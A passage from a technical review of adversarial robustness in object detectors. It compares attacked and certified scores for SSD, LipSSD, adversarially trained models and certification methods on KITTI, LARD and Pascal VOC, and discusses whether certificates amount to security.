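The evidence comes from six attacks. Two use projected gradient descent (PGD), one to increase the class loss and the other to increase the box loss. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) targets the classification of the boxes. The other three, from the TOG family, erase boxes, add false boxes or change labels. Each of the six attacks runs for 40 to 100 steps. The next table gives the lowest score under any of them.

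| Dataset and detector | Clean mAP@50 | Lowest attacked mAP@50, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 |
| LARD, SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| LARD, LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 |

The clean score drops by at most 3 points here, compared with 22 on Pascal VOC. The gains on KITTI are large, but attacks still remove most of the detector's performance on the small runways of LARD. The attacked scores for LARD come from 1,000 images and only four of the attacks. A version of FCOS, a detector without anchors, showed a similar pattern, so the benefit is not specific to SSD.

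These images are 1,024 pixels on each side, so an ε of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by only about a seventh of a grey level. On the 300-pixel Pascal VOC images, the ε of 3 used earlier changes each value by about one and a half grey levels. A LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an SSD, but no longer to run.

### Adversarial training and unseen attacks

Lébé and colleagues also tested Zhang and Wang's 2019 adversarial training method for detectors on SSD and on SLipSSD, a variant of LipSSD with looser limits and better clean performance. They trained on PGD attacks against the class loss and the box loss with ε = 1, and tested with ε = 5 on Pascal VOC. All scores are mAP@50.

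| Test | SSD | SSD, adversarial training | SLipSSD | SLipSSD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD on the class loss | 0.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| PGD on the box loss | 1.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| TOG, inventing boxes | 0.7 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| TOG, erasing boxes | 0.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| TOG, changing labels | 0.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

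Adversarial training also protected against the four attacks it had not used, although unevenly. DAG still reduced the adversarially trained SSD's score to 15.1. Adding the Lipschitz limits raised the score on all four of these attacks, by up to 15.3 points, but lowered it on the two PGD attacks.

The combination is slightly worse against an attacker who can choose the most damaging method, because its lowest score is 13.2 instead of 15.1. Lébé and colleagues emphasise its gain on unseen attacks, which makes it more attractive if nobody knows which attack to expect and the attacker does not optimise for this detector.

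Training details also matter a lot. The adversarially trained SSD scored only 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the strongest attack when trained with batch normalisation and the original training procedure.

### One table, few valid comparisons

The table below compares these results with the certificates from earlier sections. "Attacked" is the lowest score reported under any attack, and a dash means no such score is available.

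| Method | Guarantee | Perturbation set | Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's robust loss on PIXOR | Deterministic, near training features | Features, κ = 0.001 | KITTI | – | – | – |
| Exact IoU bound with CROWN | Deterministic, one box | Noise, 0.0004 per pixel | LARD | – | – | 97.2% of boxes |
| IoUCert on SSD | Deterministic, one object | Brightness, up to 0.1 | Runway images | 100% of images, by selection | 80% | 80% |
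| Median smoothing of YOLOv3 | Probabilistic | Euclidean, 0.36 | COCO | 32.0 AP50 | – | 4.2 AP50 |
| LipSSD | None | Euclidean, 3 | Pascal VOC | 56.6 mAP@50 | 16.6 | – |
| LipSSD | None | Euclidean, 1 | KITTI | 76.8 mAP@50 | 65.3 | – |
| SSD, adversarial training | None | Euclidean, 5 | Pascal VOC | 64.1 mAP@50 | 15.1 | – |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | None | Euclidean, 5 | Pascal VOC | 61.2 mAP@50 | 13.2 | – |

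Only the last two rows can be compared directly. CROWN's 97.2% and median smoothing's 4.2% are not comparable, because the first is measured on single boxes from a small runway network and the second on a full detector applied to photographs with 80 classes. The two LipSSD rows differ in dataset, image size and ε. The rows without a guarantee cannot be ranked against the certified scores, because an attacked score is an upper limit on the worst-case score and a certified score is a lower limit.

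Some perturbation sets contain others. On a 256 by 256 colour image, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.36 contains all noise of up to 0.0008 per pixel value, twice the radius in the CROWN row. The median-smoothing guarantee therefore covers a larger set than the CROWN certificate, which is one reason for its lower score. But a noise certificate of 0.0004 per value covers only Euclidean changes of length up to 0.0004, because an attacker could put the whole change into one value.

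The table would benefit from a detector trained on IBP bounds. Lébé and colleagues report that Nirala and Sarkar used IBP to both train and certify a modified YOLOv2, on 128 by 128 pixel runway crops under per-pixel noise, but give no scores for it.

### Is a certified detector secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. Suppose an attack has erased a car from a detector's output. The attacked image may have its own certificate, which proves that small further changes will not bring the car back. Researchers have true labels for their test images, but a deployed system has none for its inputs, so it cannot use a certificate to determine whether an image is clean.

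Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certified radius learn where not to search. Attackers can also make changes that the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating the image, and many certified radii are too small to cover all the changes that people cannot see. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection. They argue that partial protection may not be better than none, because false confidence could outweigh the benefit. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how users of certified systems behave.

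A certificate does protect against an attacker who stays within the certified set, as Cullen and colleagues accept. If an attacked image is within ε of the clean one and has a certificate of radius ε, the clean image is inside the certified set, so both images get the same prediction. But defenders can rely on this only if they know the attacker's limits, and they usually cannot know them when the attacker is free to choose the perturbation.

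The case for certificates is stronger in aviation and driving, because many disturbances there don't come from an adversary. For example, engineers can measure how much a camera's exposure varies, specify a range of brightness changes, and check labelled test images against it before deployment. For the SSD in the table, IoUCert proved robustness on 40 of the 50 images and disproved it on the other 10. Engineers could respond to the 10 failures by retraining the detector or restricting the exposure. For the other 40 images, testing could not have proved robustness, even if every test had passed.

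Such a certificate is still narrow. Separate proofs for brightness and contrast do not cover both changing at once, and neither covers rain, glare or a sticker on the runway. The test images must also represent the scenes the system will encounter. Cullen and colleagues recommend treating certificates as one part of continuous risk assessment, which suits these uses.

### When to do without a certificate

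An adversarially trained detector without a certificate is the better choice for tasks that need a full-size detector, many classes and several objects per image, if the main concern is small changes to individual pixels. No deterministic method can currently certify such a detector at a useful radius. Median smoothing can give a probabilistic guarantee, but it reduced YOLOv3's clean AP50 by a third, requires 2,000 runs per image and guaranteed an AP50 of only 4.2%. Adversarial training lowered SSD's score on clean images by about 15 points and adds no computation when the detector runs. The case for adversarial training is stronger if other sensors or a human operator can catch a missed object.

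Measured robustness is not enough when a requirement allows no failures within a stated range, because a detector that withstands six attacks may still fail under a seventh. A proof may be feasible for a small detector with one object per image and a disturbance with one or two parameters, and the requirement then justifies some loss of performance on clean images.

Engineers may not have to choose between certified bounds and measured robustness for brightness and contrast changes. The small competition YOLO was trained adversarially, and IoUCert proved that a reduced YOLOv2 from the same series of competitions is robust to moderate brightness changes on most images. For pixel noise, engineers usually have to choose before training because, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable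 time, even when the networks are classifiers.
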